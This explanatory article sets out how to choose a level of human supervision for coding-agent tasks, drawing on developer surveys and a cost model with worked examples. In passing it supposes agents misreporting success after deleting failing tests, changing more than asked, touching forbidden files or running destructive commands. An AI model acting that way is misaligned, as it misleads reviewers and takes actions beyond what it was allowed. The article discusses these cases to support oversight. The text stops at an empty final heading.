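# Which tasks can be safely delegated to coding agents: lookups, code changes and incident response

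## What it means to delegate work to a coding agent

A coding agent is a language model that works through a software task in many steps, reading files, running commands and editing code until it has a result. Examples include Claude Code from Anthropic, Codex from OpenAI and GitHub's Copilot coding agent. A person who delegates a task stops doing the work but may still check it, in more or less detail, before or after it takes effect. Three tasks at an imaginary online retailer illustrate the range.

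Full delegation means that people use an agent's results without checking each one, though they may still run automatic checks and review occasional samples. For example, a manager wants to know how many payments failed last week. An agent with read-only access to the payments database writes and runs a query, and the manager pastes the resulting number into a report. Nobody repeats the query, though an analyst might check one such count in twenty. The task suits full delegation because it is a structured lookup, which is a read-only task with a precise question and a fixed form of answer. This assumes the company has settled whether a card that fails twice and then works counts as a failure.

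The same company has a bug in its refund code that gives too much money back to customers who paid partly with a gift card. The agent finds the faulty calculation, rewrites it and submits the new version. A developer reads the change, asks for one correction and approves it before the new code starts to handle refunds. This is supervised collaboration, because the agent produces the work and a person reviews it before it takes effect.

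Then the payment service goes down at three in the morning. The agent searches the error logs and the list of recent changes, and proposes going back to yesterday's version of the service. An engineer reviews the proposal and either lets the agent run the command or runs it herself. Going back could make the outage worse, because yesterday's version may be unable to read the records that today's version has written. Under this kind of heavy supervision, the agent investigates and proposes, and a person approves or performs each step that changes a live system.

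The same agent could do all three tasks, but they differ in how much effort it takes to check the result, how likely an error is to go unnoticed, and whether anyone can undo the damage. The rule for choosing a level of supervision is based on these differences.

### How the agent works

A language model by itself only produces text. The software around it, which engineers call the harness, gives it a set of tools (search these files, edit that one, run this command), runs the tools that the model requests, and feeds the output back to the model as more text. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes the resulting behaviour as a loop of gathering context, taking action and verifying results. In its guide for developers who build their own agents on the same software, Anthropic breaks the loop into five steps:

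1. The harness passes the model the user's request, along with standing instructions, descriptions of the tools and the conversation so far.
2. The model responds with text, with requests for one or more tools, or with both.
3. The harness runs those tools and returns their output to the model.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat for as long as the model keeps requesting tools.
5. When the model responds with text alone, the loop ends and the user receives that text as the final answer.

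The guide gives the example of a request to fix the failing tests for a file of login code. A test is a small program that runs a piece of the code and checks whether the result is what its author expected. The agent first runs the tests and gets three failures. It reads the login code and the test file, then edits the code and runs the tests again, and all three pass. Finally, it reports in one sentence that it has fixed the bug. This takes four turns, where a turn is one pass through the loop. A question about which files a folder contains might take two or three turns, while reorganising the login code and updating its tests can take dozens of tool calls.

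The loop normally ends when the model stops requesting tools and generates a closing message, which it can do whether or not the task is complete. Anthropic's *Loop engineering* acknowledges this, saying that the agent hands back something it "believes works". A developer can also cap the number of turns, which may end the run partway through the task. With a cap of two, the run above would have stopped before the edit.

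Between steps 2 and 3, after the model has requested an action but before the harness carries it out, a fixed rule or a person can refuse the request. The model then receives a rejection message and, Anthropic reports, typically tries a different approach or answers that it could not proceed. Heavy supervision depends on this interval because an engineer has to approve commands before they run.

All this makes it hard to say what "the agent" can do in general. In *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, a critical review of research on agents, Zhu and Cai (2026) analyse whole configurations, written as S = (M, H, E, U), where M is the model, H the harness, E the environment it acts in, and U the user or institution that delegates the work. They cite SWE-agent, a research system whose designers gave a language model its own commands for navigating, editing and testing code, and argued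 from the results that the design of such commands materially affects an agent's behaviour. Permissions are also part of the configuration. For example, a model with an administrator's password can issue a refund by mistake, which the same model could not do if it could only read the payments database.

### The result and the actions behind it

After an agent's run, a person has two things to check. The first is the result, whether that is the number, the rewritten refund code or the proposed command. The second is the series of actions that led to it, meaning the queries the agent ran, the files it opened and the commands it executed.

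The agent's closing message is a poor substitute for the changed files or the record of its actions. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* explains that a software agent's main output is often the code it writes or edits on the user's machine, and that the closing message signals that the agent has finished and control returns to the user. A message reporting that all tests pass could be true whether the agent repaired the code or deleted the failing tests. The changed files would show which it did, and the record of actions would show whether it ran the tests at all. Zhu and Cai use "verifiable" only where evidence outside the model's own narrative can establish success, compliance with policy and important side effects.

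Vendors do keep such records. Claude Code writes each message, tool use and result to a plain text file on the user's machine. According to GitHub's *Managing agent sessions*, Copilot's session logs show the tools it used to understand the code, change it and validate the change, along with the model's internal reasoning (which, by Zhu and Cai's standard, is presumably still narrative). In March 2026 GitHub began linking every change the agent saves to the full log, so that a reviewer, or an auditor much later, can look up why the agent made the change (GitHub, *Trace any Copilot coding agent commit to its session logs*, 2026).

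Whether to focus on the agent's result or its actions depends on the task. A count of 1,402 failed payments looks as plausible as a count of 1,204, so anyone checking it has to read the query. For the refund bug, most of what matters is in the changed code. When a person examines that code before accepting it, this is called code review. In the outage, the actions matter most, and they need to be checked before the agent takes them. When a person permits a step the agent proposes, such as running a command or reading a file, this is called action approval. A developer can do either without the other, and a company where people approve commands all day may still have nobody reading the code.

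### Tests, version control and live systems

A few pieces of ordinary software practice decide how much a check can catch and how much a team can undo.

Tests catch errors automatically, but only in the behaviour they check. A test for the refund code might set up a €50 order, with €20 paid by gift card and €30 by credit card, and fail unless exactly €30 goes back to the credit card. That test wouldn't check the refund for an order that the customer has already partly returned. Zhu and Cai call tests partial specifications because they encode only some of the behaviour that people intend.

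Version control is software, most often Git, that keeps every saved state of a body of code. Each saved set of changes is called a commit. Developers can return to an earlier state or view a diff, which is a line-by-line comparison of any two states. A pull request is a set of changes that a developer or an agent submits for review. Merging the pull request adds those changes to the main code. In the refund case, the agent's output is a pull request.

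Production is the live system, with real customers and money. Staging is a copy of it where a team tests changes before they reach customers. On-call engineers, like the one in the outage case, take turns being reachable, including at night, to respond when something in production breaks.

An agent's actions on live systems can be harder to undo than its edits to files. Claude Code copies each file before editing it, so the user can restore the earlier version. Anthropic warns that these copies, called checkpoints, cover only file changes, not actions on remote systems such as databases, deployments (the release of new code to running machines) or APIs (the interfaces through which programs use one another's services). A bad line in the refund code takes a few minutes to fix while it is still in a pull request. If it reaches production and pays out a thousand wrong refunds, a developer can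 restore the old code just as quickly, but that doesn't recover the money.

### Who decides and who acts

In 1995, Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris published a finer scale than the three levels of supervision, in a study of how people perform when automation has taken them out of the loop. *You Shall Not Pass!* (Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues, 2026) adapted it to software work for a survey of 448 developers at Microsoft. The scale has five levels, ordered by who decides and who acts. The examples in the last column apply it to the refund bug.

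| Level | Developer | AI | With the refund bug |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. None | Decides and acts | No role | A developer finds and fixes the bug alone |
| 2. Decision support | Decides and acts | Suggests | The agent points to the faulty line; a developer rewrites it |
| 3. Consensual | Decides and acts | Acts | The agent writes the fix; it takes effect once a developer approves it |
| 4. Monitored | May veto | Decides and acts | The agent merges its own fix; a developer may overrule it |
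| 5. Full automation | No role | Decides and acts | The agent merges and releases the fix, and nobody looks |

Choudhuri and colleagues single out two boundaries on this scale. At the action boundary, between decision support and the consensual level, the AI goes from only advising to producing the code or carrying out the step. At the decision-making boundary, between the consensual and monitored levels, the developer's sign-off goes from required to optional.

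Crossing the decision-making boundary from the consensual to the monitored level matters when the developer is busy, because a change the developer hasn't read then goes ahead instead of waiting. The difference can look small because the developer can stop the agent at either level.

This reference, not Choudhuri and colleagues, maps the three levels of supervision onto the scale. Full delegation covers the top two levels, monitored (somebody watches the results and can step in) and full automation (nobody does). Supervised collaboration is the consensual level. Heavy supervision can fall on either side of the action boundary. It is decision support if the engineer types the command herself, and consensual if she approves the command and the agent runs it. Level 1 has no counterpart because it involves no delegation.

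Supervised collaboration and heavy supervision overlap, but they differ in what the person approves. The developer approves a finished change to the refund code and does not care much how many files the agent opened to make it, while the engineer approves individual steps on a running system. The five-level scale doesn't capture this difference because it assigns one level to each task. Choudhuri and colleagues chose a single level so that very different kinds of work could be compared, rather than use a framework by Raja Parasuraman and colleagues that assigns separate levels to acquiring information, analysing it, deciding and acting. That framework arguably fits the outage better, because the agent there collects and analyses logs without asking anyone but changes nothing without permission.

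### What "safely" means

From here on, a task is safely delegated if errors are rare, somebody notices them in time, or somebody can repair them without too much effort or harm. The agent may still make errors. Developers do too, which is why code review existed before coding agents.

Even rare errors add up when a task repeats. Zhu and Cai note that if an agent succeeds with probability p and its errors are independent, it succeeds k times in a row with probability p<sup>k</sup>. By this formula, an agent that gets the weekly count of failed payments right 99% of the time has about a 59% chance of getting through a year without a mistake. That is probably good enough if the company uses the counts for a chart in an internal report, but probably not if it uses them in a filing with a regulator.

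The errors to worry about most are silent failures, wrong results that raise no error and pass the existing checks, so nobody notices them at the time. For example, a query that omits one payment provider still returns a plausible number, whereas a crash is obvious. But noticing an error helps only if there is still time to act. An engineer who sees at once that the agent has deleted the only copy of the payment records can do nothing about it. For an action like that, a good success rate and an alert observer offer little reassurance, and a person needs to review the action before the agent takes it.

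## How developers sort their work in practice

Since coding agents came into wide use in 2025, researchers have asked developers several times which tasks they delegate to them. Researchers ran some of these surveys inside companies that sell AI tools, so the respondents had good access to agents and probably viewed them more favourably than most developers do.

### How much they hand over

For *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic*, Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025 and interviewed 53 of them. On average, they reported using Claude, the company's own model, in 59% of their daily work. Yet more than half said they could "fully delegate" only 0–20% of their work to it. They described going back and forth with Claude and checking its output, especially when the task was complex or the stakes were high.

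Anthropic points out that respondents may have understood "fully delegate" differently, some as work that needs no checking and others as work reliable enough to need only a light check. An engineer who skims each of the agent's pull requests for a minute could answer 10% or 60%, depending on whether they count skimmed work as fully delegated. The survey also wasn't anonymous, and Anthropic warns that its employees may have exaggerated Claude's benefits. That bias would raise the figure, which makes the low result more believable.

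The 0–20% figure is also old. It dates from when Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 were the most capable models available, and habits were already changing. Anthropic compared 200,000 of its employees' Claude Code sessions from February and August 2025. The longest run of tool calls without human input rose from an average of 9.8 per session to 21.2, while the number of times a person stepped in with a message fell from 6.2 to 4.1. In February 2026 the company published an analysis of millions of sessions. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke et al., 2026) cites it as showing that experienced users let the agent act without asking more often, but also interrupted it more often. These findings describe how people supervise an agent during a session, not how much of its work they use unchecked, so they can't update the 0–20% figure.

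The Microsoft survey by Choudhuri and colleagues asked developers to write where they wanted AI to play the biggest role in their work over the next one to three years, and what they did not want it to handle. Three language models from different companies then placed each of the 1,535 answers on the five-level scale of who decides and who acts, choosing the highest level the developer would accept. Each answer received the level that most of the models chose. Two researchers re-coded a sample by hand and largely agreed with the models.

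In 74% of the answers, the developer wanted to sign off on the AI's work before it took effect, or wanted the AI to do less than that. Another 10% let the AI go ahead unless a developer vetoed it, and 16% accepted full automation. So about a quarter of the answers allowed full delegation, even though the question invited people to imagine better tools. (This isn't comparable with Anthropic's 0–20%, which is a share of a person's work and not a share of answers.)

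### What they hand over

In the interviews, Anthropic's staff named fairly consistent criteria for giving a task to Claude:

- They can check the result easily. One engineer praised Claude for everything where "validation effort isn't large in comparison to creation effort".
- The task is well defined, or separate enough from the rest of the project.
- The quality of the code isn't critical, as with throwaway code for debugging or research.
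- The task is repetitive or boring.
- They know little about the area, but expect the task to be simple.
- Explaining the task takes less time than doing it. One engineer probably wouldn't bother with Claude for anything under ten minutes.

The developers kept high-level thinking for themselves, as well as design decisions that depend on taste or on knowing the organisation. Many said this boundary kept shifting. Design and planning rose from 1.0% of Claude Code use at the company in February 2025 to 9.9% in August.

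Tasks that meet the first three criteria are safer to delegate, because errors in them are easier to find or do less harm. Boredom and speed are matters of convenience. Knowing little about the area is a more worrying reason to delegate, because the developer is less likely to notice a mistake. A security engineer at Anthropic recalled a proposal from Claude that was "really smart in the dangerous way", meaning that only someone with experience would have seen the problem.

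*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports the same habit, from interviews in July and August 2025 with 17 developers, 12 of them at Microsoft. Several trusted the agent most where they knew least, because they couldn't judge its work. One developer had released a feature in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier, after reading every line and deciding it "looked legit". Some of Anthropic's engineers did the opposite and used Claude only where they could follow everything it did.

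Choudhuri and colleagues compared broad categories of work, with development as the baseline, and reported the differences as odds ratios. Suppose a developer has a 25% chance of letting AI go beyond sign-off in development work, which is odds of 1 to 3. In a category with an odds ratio of 0.42, the odds fall to 0.42 to 3, a chance of about 12%. The last column of the table applies the same hypothetical 25% to each category.

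| Category | Work it covers | Odds ratio | A 25% chance becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development | Coding, bug fixing, refactoring (restructuring code without changing what it does) | Baseline | 25% |
| Quality and risk | Testing, code review, security and compliance | 1.67 | 36% |
| Infrastructure and operations | Release pipelines, environment setup, monitoring, customer support | 0.79 (not significant) | 21% |
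| Design and planning | System design, requirements, project planning | 0.42 | 12% |
| Meta-work | Documentation, learning, research, communication, mentoring | 0.33 | 10% |

The ratio for quality and risk is high even though the category includes security. Choudhuri and colleagues suggest that this is because an extra test or scan adds a safeguard, and because such work already involves checking. Developers were happy to let AI generate tests and scan for vulnerabilities, but they wanted the final say in code review and in deciding which tests to run. In the raw counts, 26% of the answers in this category went beyond sign-off, the same share as for all work, so this category probably does not differ much from the others.

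The data can't show whether developers are more cautious with infrastructure and operations than with ordinary code, as one might expect given that live systems are involved. The category combines setting up a test machine with monitoring production, and people may well feel differently about the two.

Each developer also rated how accountable they felt for a task, how much they identified with it, how demanding it was and how much it mattered. The odds that they let AI produce the work at all fell by 18% with each standard deviation of accountability. The odds that they took the later step of making sign-off optional fell by 22% with each standard deviation of identification with the task and rose by 20% with each standard deviation of demand. The task's importance made no measurable difference at either step.

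With the refund bug at the online retailer, for instance, a developer who has to answer for wrong payouts might take suggestions from the agent but write the fix herself. A colleague who enjoys this kind of puzzle might let the agent write the fix but insist on approving it. A third developer, with forty other bugs waiting, might let the agent write and merge the fix. The associations of accountability, enjoyment and workload with delegation may not be causal, but the one with workload is uncomfortable, because a heavy workload leaves less time for review without making the agent's code any better.

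### The developer matters more than the kind of task

In August and September 2026, Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 people who used coding agents, recruited through social media and Prolific, a platform that pays people to take part in research. Respondents rated how much autonomy they gave their agents in 11 development activities, from 1 (close supervision) to 5 (independent work). Of the respondents, 53% gave testing a 4 or 5, and 51% gave documentation one of those ratings. Security and compliance was near the bottom at 39%, and planning was lowest at 34%.

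But developers disagreed widely about every activity. Even for testing, 12% supervised the agent closely, and even for planning, 13% let it work independently. In a statistical model by Wu and colleagues, differences between activities explained 2.1% of the variation in the ratings. Some developers gave agents more autonomy than others did across all activities, and this explained 27.6%. The remaining 70.3% includes measurement error and differences in how individual developers treat particular activities.

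This seems to contradict the Microsoft survey, where the category of work made a clear difference. Wu and colleagues point out that the two surveys asked about different things. Developers who say how much autonomy they would accept may think about what could go wrong, but when they actually use an agent, they may go more by habit and convenience. Many agents make this easy, because one permission setting often covers everything the agent does in a session or project. A developer who switches off approval prompts to write tests may leave them off for the security fix that follows.

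The samples differ too. Choudhuri and colleagues surveyed only developers at Microsoft, a company that is keen on AI. They also left out 412 people whose written answers had too little content, so their results lean towards people who had more to say about AI. Wu and colleagues' respondents came from 25 countries, and about a third answered as freelance or independent developers. The surveys may also cover different generations of tools, but Choudhuri and colleagues don't give a date for theirs when describing their method.

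Still, the two surveys agree more than their headline results suggest. Both found that the kind of work has some effect and that the person has a much larger one. In the Microsoft data, the task characteristics and developer traits in Choudhuri and colleagues' main model together explained 7% of the variation in accepted autonomy. The model explained 49% once it also allowed for each person's general tendency to accept more or less autonomy. An effect with an odds ratio of 0.42 can be real and still leave most of the variation unexplained.

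This doesn't mean that the task hardly matters. "Testing" can mean writing one test for a €50 refund, or deciding whether the whole payment system is ready for the Christmas rush. The survey categories mix such tasks together. Choudhuri and colleagues put testing and security in one category, and these came first and near the bottom in the ratings that Wu and colleagues collected. Documentation ranked second in those ratings, but at Microsoft it was part of meta-work, the category with the lowest odds. (Choudhuri and colleagues do note that developers would delegate documentation further than the rest of that category.)

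Ververs, Dadkhah and Prechelt (2026), in *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent*, used finer descriptions. In August and September 2026 they asked 242 developers, most of them in Germany, who should do each of 19 pieces of work. The answers ranged from "the human alone" to "the agent alone". Among the 171 who used coding agents, the split often ran through the middle of an activity:

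| Activity | Mainly or only for the human | Mainly or only for the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Refactoring | Deciding when and why to do it (74%) | Carrying out the mechanical changes (78%) |
| Making a change | Defining what counts as evidence that it works (73%) | Writing it and checking it with tests (66%) |
| Setting up environments | Designing them and their safety boundaries (69%) | Doing the setup once somebody has chosen it (61%) |

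Respondents also gave the agent most of the work of tracing how a program runs and summarising how its parts fit together (70%), which is close to a lookup. But 86% made the final decision themselves about whether a change was ready to ship.

Two further questions described tasks by their features instead of by a label. One task was clear, familiar and easy to check. The other involved an unfamiliar system or subtle requirements, and its mistakes would not be obvious. Respondents chose between dividing the work, with hand-offs they could inspect, and working closely with the agent while paying continuous attention. Among agent users, 34% leaned towards working closely with the agent on the first task and 78% on the second.

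That gap is much larger than the one between testing and planning in the survey by Wu and colleagues, though the questions are too different for a strict comparison. The two tasks also differ in several ways, so it isn't clear whether familiarity or ease of checking changed people's answers. The gap still suggests that developers consider features of a task that a word like "testing" leaves out.

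### Small pieces, and when developers step in

Developers who report delegating work on a new feature usually mean that they gave it to the agent in parts. The developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed broke larger tasks into chunks, each of which, as one put it, "has minimal side effects and can be testable independently". For the online retailer, a chunk might be a single function that takes an order and its payments and returns the amount owed to each card. The agent then edits fewer files, and the developer can test the function before moving on.

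Splitting work into small pieces also leaves the agent with fewer decisions. One developer learned not to leave the agent completely unsupervised, because it would make an important technical choice in one part of a project, then lose track of it hours later and choose differently elsewhere.

How closely the developers reviewed the results depended on what the code was for. One developer working on established software read and approved every line, because colleagues relied on that developer to know exactly how the code worked. Another was happy to let the agent "run wild" on a prototype. Few developers watched the agent work. Dhanorkar and colleagues suspect this is because small tasks finish quickly, so a glance was enough.

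A year later, 57% of the respondents to Wu and colleagues said they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed. Longer tasks might explain the difference, but so might the different sample. The reasons they gave for intervening mostly had to do with misunderstandings:

- The agent misunderstood the task or went in the wrong direction (65%).
- It chose a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%).
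- It changed more than they had asked for (51%).
- It was about to modify files it should not touch (35%).
- It was about to run a risky or destructive command (34%).

Developers also wanted the agent to stop and ask at certain points. The check-ins they wanted partly matched the problems they had seen. Among those who had stepped in because of a misunderstood task, 66% wanted the agent to check in when instructions were ambiguous, compared with 40% of the others. But the most popular of the reported check-ins, at 65%, was before changes to critical, production or security-sensitive code. This fits the lower numbers for risky commands if such moments are rare but expensive. (Being asked doesn't guarantee a careful answer, since 64% often approved at least one type of action without close review.)

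Wu and colleagues also asked what would make developers willing to give agents more autonomy. In two thirds of the 175 responses, developers asked for more reliable agents. In 59%, they asked for limits on what the agent can do, a clear view of what it is doing, or a way to undo its actions. One respondent would feel more comfortable giving an agent broad freedom if the agent could not easily cause "a large, silent failure".

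### Practitioners' own sorting schemes

Ververs and colleagues studied what four well-known programmers published about their use of agents in 2025. Three of the four sort their work in different ways.

Armin Ronacher decides what to delegate to AI by whether he could put his name to the result, and there are some tasks he doesn't give it because he knows he couldn't. He pays close attention to a system's architecture, its code layout and how it uses its database.

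Simon Willison looks for problems with clear success criteria that take a lot of tedious trial and error to solve well. An agent can keep trying until it meets the criteria. He says code takes much less effort to review when he wrote the specification himself, because he only needs to confirm that it does what he had already decided.

Peter Steinberger often starts work on a user interface with a deliberately vague request, then watches the page change in his browser and asks for the next adjustment. He can be vague because he sees each result at once. For him, the hard part is designing distributed systems and choosing the right database structure and dependencies (other people's code that a program relies on).

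The survey respondents described their own schemes. One hands over a task entirely if the desired outcome is clear and they know how to test it, often running several projects at once. This developer explores unfamiliar systems together with the agent. Another works in phases, first setting up the project and sketching its structure with the agent, then working with it to write a minimal version that a person can easily understand. After that, the developer gives agents small tasks whose results they can check systematically, and finally reviews the whole project with the agent.

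The pattern that Ververs and colleagues found most often in these written answers separates steps for the human alone, steps for the agent alone and steps they do together. This is the closest match to the split between full delegation, supervised collaboration and heavy supervision, but it isn't quite the same. A person often reviews the result of a step for the agent alone, which makes it supervised collaboration. A step for the human alone excludes an agent that investigates an outage but needs permission before it changes anything. The wish for a check-in before production changes is closer to heavy supervision than any of these personal schemes.

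### Acceptance and success

All of this evidence concerns what developers accept, and they can misjudge how well an agent serves them. Wu and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Joel Becker and colleagues in which experienced open-source developers believed AI tools had sped them up, although they took 19% longer to finish their tasks. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, half of the respondents admitted they sometimes approved code they did not fully understand because rewriting it would take too long. Developers' reluctance to delegate is no better a guide, because some keep tasks they enjoy even when an agent might do them well.

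Surveys are especially likely to miss silent failures, because respondents can only report the errors they know about. A manager who hasn't noticed that the weekly count of failed payments has been wrong since March would say that delegating the count works fine.

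## How to decide the level of supervision for a task

Developers' willingness to delegate a task is a poor guide to whether they should, so the choice has to rest on the task. A developer can place most tasks by asking six questions in order:

1. Is the request precise?
2. Does the answer have a fixed form?
3. How much work is checking the answer, compared with doing the task?
4. Would anyone notice an error?
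5. Can somebody undo the result?
6. Does the agent have the context it needs?

These overlap with the criteria that Anthropic's engineers named, minus the ones about boredom and convenience.

### Why each question matters

An agent given an imprecise request may do competent work on the wrong problem. If the online retailer hasn't settled what counts as a failed payment, two sound queries can return different numbers, and a reviewer can't call either wrong. Requests that depend on taste are harder still. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) expect that designing a compelling logo, for example, will need a person who keeps supplying preferences as the drafts come in.

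When the answer has a fixed form, such as one number or a list of order IDs, a program can immediately reject some bad results, such as a negative count or an order ID that doesn't exist. The fixed form is no evidence that the answer is right, but it does give the reviewer less to read. A page of prose about why payments fail may contain a dozen claims, any of which could be wrong.

The effort of checking varies widely between tasks. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei points out that a sudoku takes a long time to solve but almost no time to check, while checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as long as adding them. He says the same is true of some data-processing programs, since following someone else's code can take as long as writing it. Lookups may therefore not always be quick to check. Some claims take much longer to check than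 to make. Someone can claim in seconds that a diet of bison and broccoli is healthy, but finding out whether it is would take years.

Preparation can make work easier to check. Wei gives the examples of an answer key for a maths problem and thorough tests for code. The retailer could compare the agent's count with a monthly statement from its payment provider. Somebody still has to write the tests or obtain the statement, so preparation makes most sense for tasks that come up repeatedly.

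The risk of a silent failure matters separately from how long a deliberate check takes. If the new refund code underpays one customer in two hundred by a few cents, a year may pass before anyone complains.

If people notice an error, the next concern is whether they can undo the damage, and how fast. Tomašev and colleagues contrast drafting an email with sending it, and flagging a database entry with deleting the database. The agent may need the same skill for both actions in each pair, but only the draft and the flag give a person time to correct a mistake.

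Finally, an agent may lack facts that everyone on the team knows, for instance that the retailer's older orders store prices without tax. *How much can you delegate to agents?*, a guide from the product-analytics company PostHog, describes a real case involving feature flags, which turn a function on for some users and not others. An engineer had to replace an assumption that affected every flag at the company and that no text search could find. The engineer did the core migration by hand, then gave agents the safer job of porting the finished logic to the company's toolkits for JavaScript, PHP, Ruby and Flutter.

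PostHog attributes much of agents' lack of autonomy to missing context and recommends giving them structured, up-to-date information. But Tomašev and colleagues note that a task that needs a lot of sensitive background exposes more private data to whoever does it.

### From answers to a level

A task with good answers to all six questions suits full delegation. Supervised collaboration fits better if the result needs judgement to check but can wait for a reviewer before it takes effect, as with the refund code. Actions that change a live system and are hard to reverse need heavy supervision, even if the request is precise and the agent has all the context it needs.

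PostHog uses a shorter scheme with just two questions, whether the work is easy to check and whether a mistake is cheap to undo. The combinations give four levels of autonomy:

| | Cheap to undo | Costly to undo |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to check | The agent works by itself, for example adding tests to existing code | The agent does the work, and a safety check comes before the merge |
| Hard to check | The agent drafts, and a person judges each draft | The agent only assists |

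The safety check can be automated instead of relying on a person to read the code. A PostHog engineer had an agent rewrite the program that interprets every database query at the company. He barely read the new code because he had an automatic way to tell right output from wrong. The new version first ran in "shadow mode", processing real requests without anyone relying on its output, and then took over in stages.

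The right level of autonomy depends partly on how good the model is, although PostHog also claims that the two are unrelated. A better model makes fewer errors, so an unchecked result is more likely to be correct, but a deleted database is still just as hard to restore. A team needs numbers to decide whether a check that takes somewhat more work is worthwhile when errors are somewhat rarer.

### What delegation costs

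The costs of delegating a task depend on six quantities. A company can measure these costs in minutes of staff time, converting money into minutes at, say, €1 each.

- A is the cost of briefing the agent.
- V is the cost of checking the result.
- p is the chance that the result is wrong.
- d is the share of wrong results that the check catches.
- R is the cost of repairing an error that the check has caught.
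- L is the loss from an error that gets through.

The average cost of delegating the task is then

A + V + p[dR + (1 − d)L]

The square brackets hold the average cost of an error. The check catches a share d of errors, which cost R each, and misses the rest, which cost L each. Without a check, V and d are both zero and the formula shrinks to A + pL. A check therefore pays when

V + p[dR + (1 − d)L] < pL

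Moving the error terms to the right-hand side leaves

V < p × d × (L − R)

The right-hand side is the average saving from a check. A check saves something only when there is an error (p) and the reviewer catches it (d), in which case a repair costing R replaces a loss of L. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (Lonkar, 2026) proposes a broadly similar rule, based on potential losses, for deciding which uncertain readings of invoices and bank statements a human should review.

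A team should also compare the total with H, the cost of doing the task without an agent. H includes the losses from human mistakes, because leaving them out would mean assuming that people never make any.

The numbers in the following table are invented to illustrate the method. They are not measurements of any real agent.

| In minutes, except p and d | Lookup | Code change | Live repair |
|---|---|---|---|
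| Briefing (A) | 2 | 10 | 5 |
| Checking (V) | 5 | 30 | 10 |
| Chance of error (p) | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.35 |
| Share of errors caught (d) | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Repair (R) | 5 | 30 | 20 |
| Loss from a missed error (L) | 30 | 600 | 2,400 |
| Doing it oneself (H) | 20 | 180 | 60 |
| **Agent, unchecked** | **3.5** | **130** | **845** |
| **Agent, checked** | **7.5** | **80.2** | **188.6** |

The expected time for the lookup is 2 + 0.05 × 30 = 3.5 minutes without a check and 2 + 5 + 0.05 × (0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 30) = 7.5 minutes with one. The check takes five minutes and saves only one on average, so the manager should use the number without checking it.

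The code change, by contrast, is worth reviewing. Half an hour of review saves almost 80 minutes of other work on average, which reduces the total from 130 minutes to 80.2. That is less than half of the three hours a developer would need to write the fix.

In the live repair, ten minutes of checking saves 666 minutes on average, far more than in the other two cases, but the engineer still does better to carry out the repair herself, which takes 60 minutes. The agent proposes a wrong repair 35% of the time and she misses a fifth of those, so 7% of all its proposals are wrong and go ahead, and each one loses 40 hours. Approving the agent's repairs would take less time on average only if she caught more than about 95% of the wrong ones, or if the agent were wrong less than about 9% of the time. Tomašev and colleagues similarly conclude that the cost of rigorous monitoring can make a human the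 cheaper option for high-stakes tasks. The agent can still search the logs for her, since that is a separate, read-only task with much less time at stake.

### The same lookup with more at stake

Suppose the count of failed payments goes into a filing with a regulator, where a wrong number would take 3,000 minutes to deal with instead of 30. The database, query and agent are the same, but using the count now takes 152 minutes on average without a check and 37.2 with one. The lookup that was fine to delegate outright now needs a reviewer.

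The manager can count the failures herself in 20 minutes, but H is now higher than 20 because her own mistakes also waste a hundred times as much time as before. If she gets one count in a hundred wrong, her average time, including the time lost to mistakes, rises to about 50 minutes. Doing the count herself takes less time on average than using the agent and checking its work only if she is wrong less than about 0.6% of the time.

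### Checking only some results

The condition for a worthwhile check also gives a break-even error rate, p = V / [d(L − R)]. Checking is worthwhile only if the agent is wrong more often than that. The break-even rate is 25% for the lookup in an internal report, about 7.5% for the code change, and about 0.2% for the lookup in the regulator's filing.

If a team can tell which of an agent's results are more likely to be wrong, it can check those and let the others through. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) argues that getting 80% of cases right doesn't by itself show whether an agent is ready for use. That depends on whether the team can identify the wrong 20% and send them to a person.

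One study tested 16 agent systems on 750 medical audits. In each audit, the agent read a patient's record, answered a question such as whether the patient had developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a scan, and stated how confident it was. For each system, the study looked for the policy that sent the fewest audits to a human while still reaching a chosen reliability, then tested that policy on cases not used to choose it. GPT-5.4 was right in 72.8% of cases and Sonnet 5 in 72.5%, but to reach a target of 76%, people had to review 39.2% of GPT-5.4's audits and only 29.6% of Sonnet 5's.

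The result is a reason for developers to find out how easily they can spot an agent's errors before they choose it for its accuracy, although medical audits differ from software work and few companies would accept a system that gets up to a quarter of its answers wrong.

### Estimating the error rate

The obvious way to estimate p is to check a sample of results and count the errors, but a few successes are weak evidence about p. Zhu and Cai point out that a single completed run can show that a task is feasible but provides little evidence of how often the agent would fail at it.

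Suppose that the retailer's analyst checks n of the agent's counts and finds no errors. If each count had the same chance p of being wrong, independently of the others, the chance of getting n clean results would be (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)<sup>n</sup> = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n.

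With no errors in 60 results, the bound is therefore about 5%. The real error rate may be far lower, even zero, but the sample is too small to rule out one error in twenty. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends the same rule for side effects that nobody observed in a trial, provided the sample is larger than 30.

The required sample size depends on the break-even rate, below which review is no longer worthwhile. For the code change, about 40 clean results would bring the bound down to that rate, 7.5%. For the count in the regulator's filing, the analyst would need about 1,400 clean results. That would take 27 years at one count a week, so she should keep checking.

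Each failure in the sample raises the number of cases a team needs. *CORE-RL* (2026), a study of how to evaluate trained AI systems from trial runs, gives the number needed to show with 90% confidence that a failure rate is below 5%: 45 cases if none fail, 77 if one fails and 105 if two fail. The team should count every failure, because starting again after each one until it got a clean run would make the bound invalid.

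### What the sample has to look like

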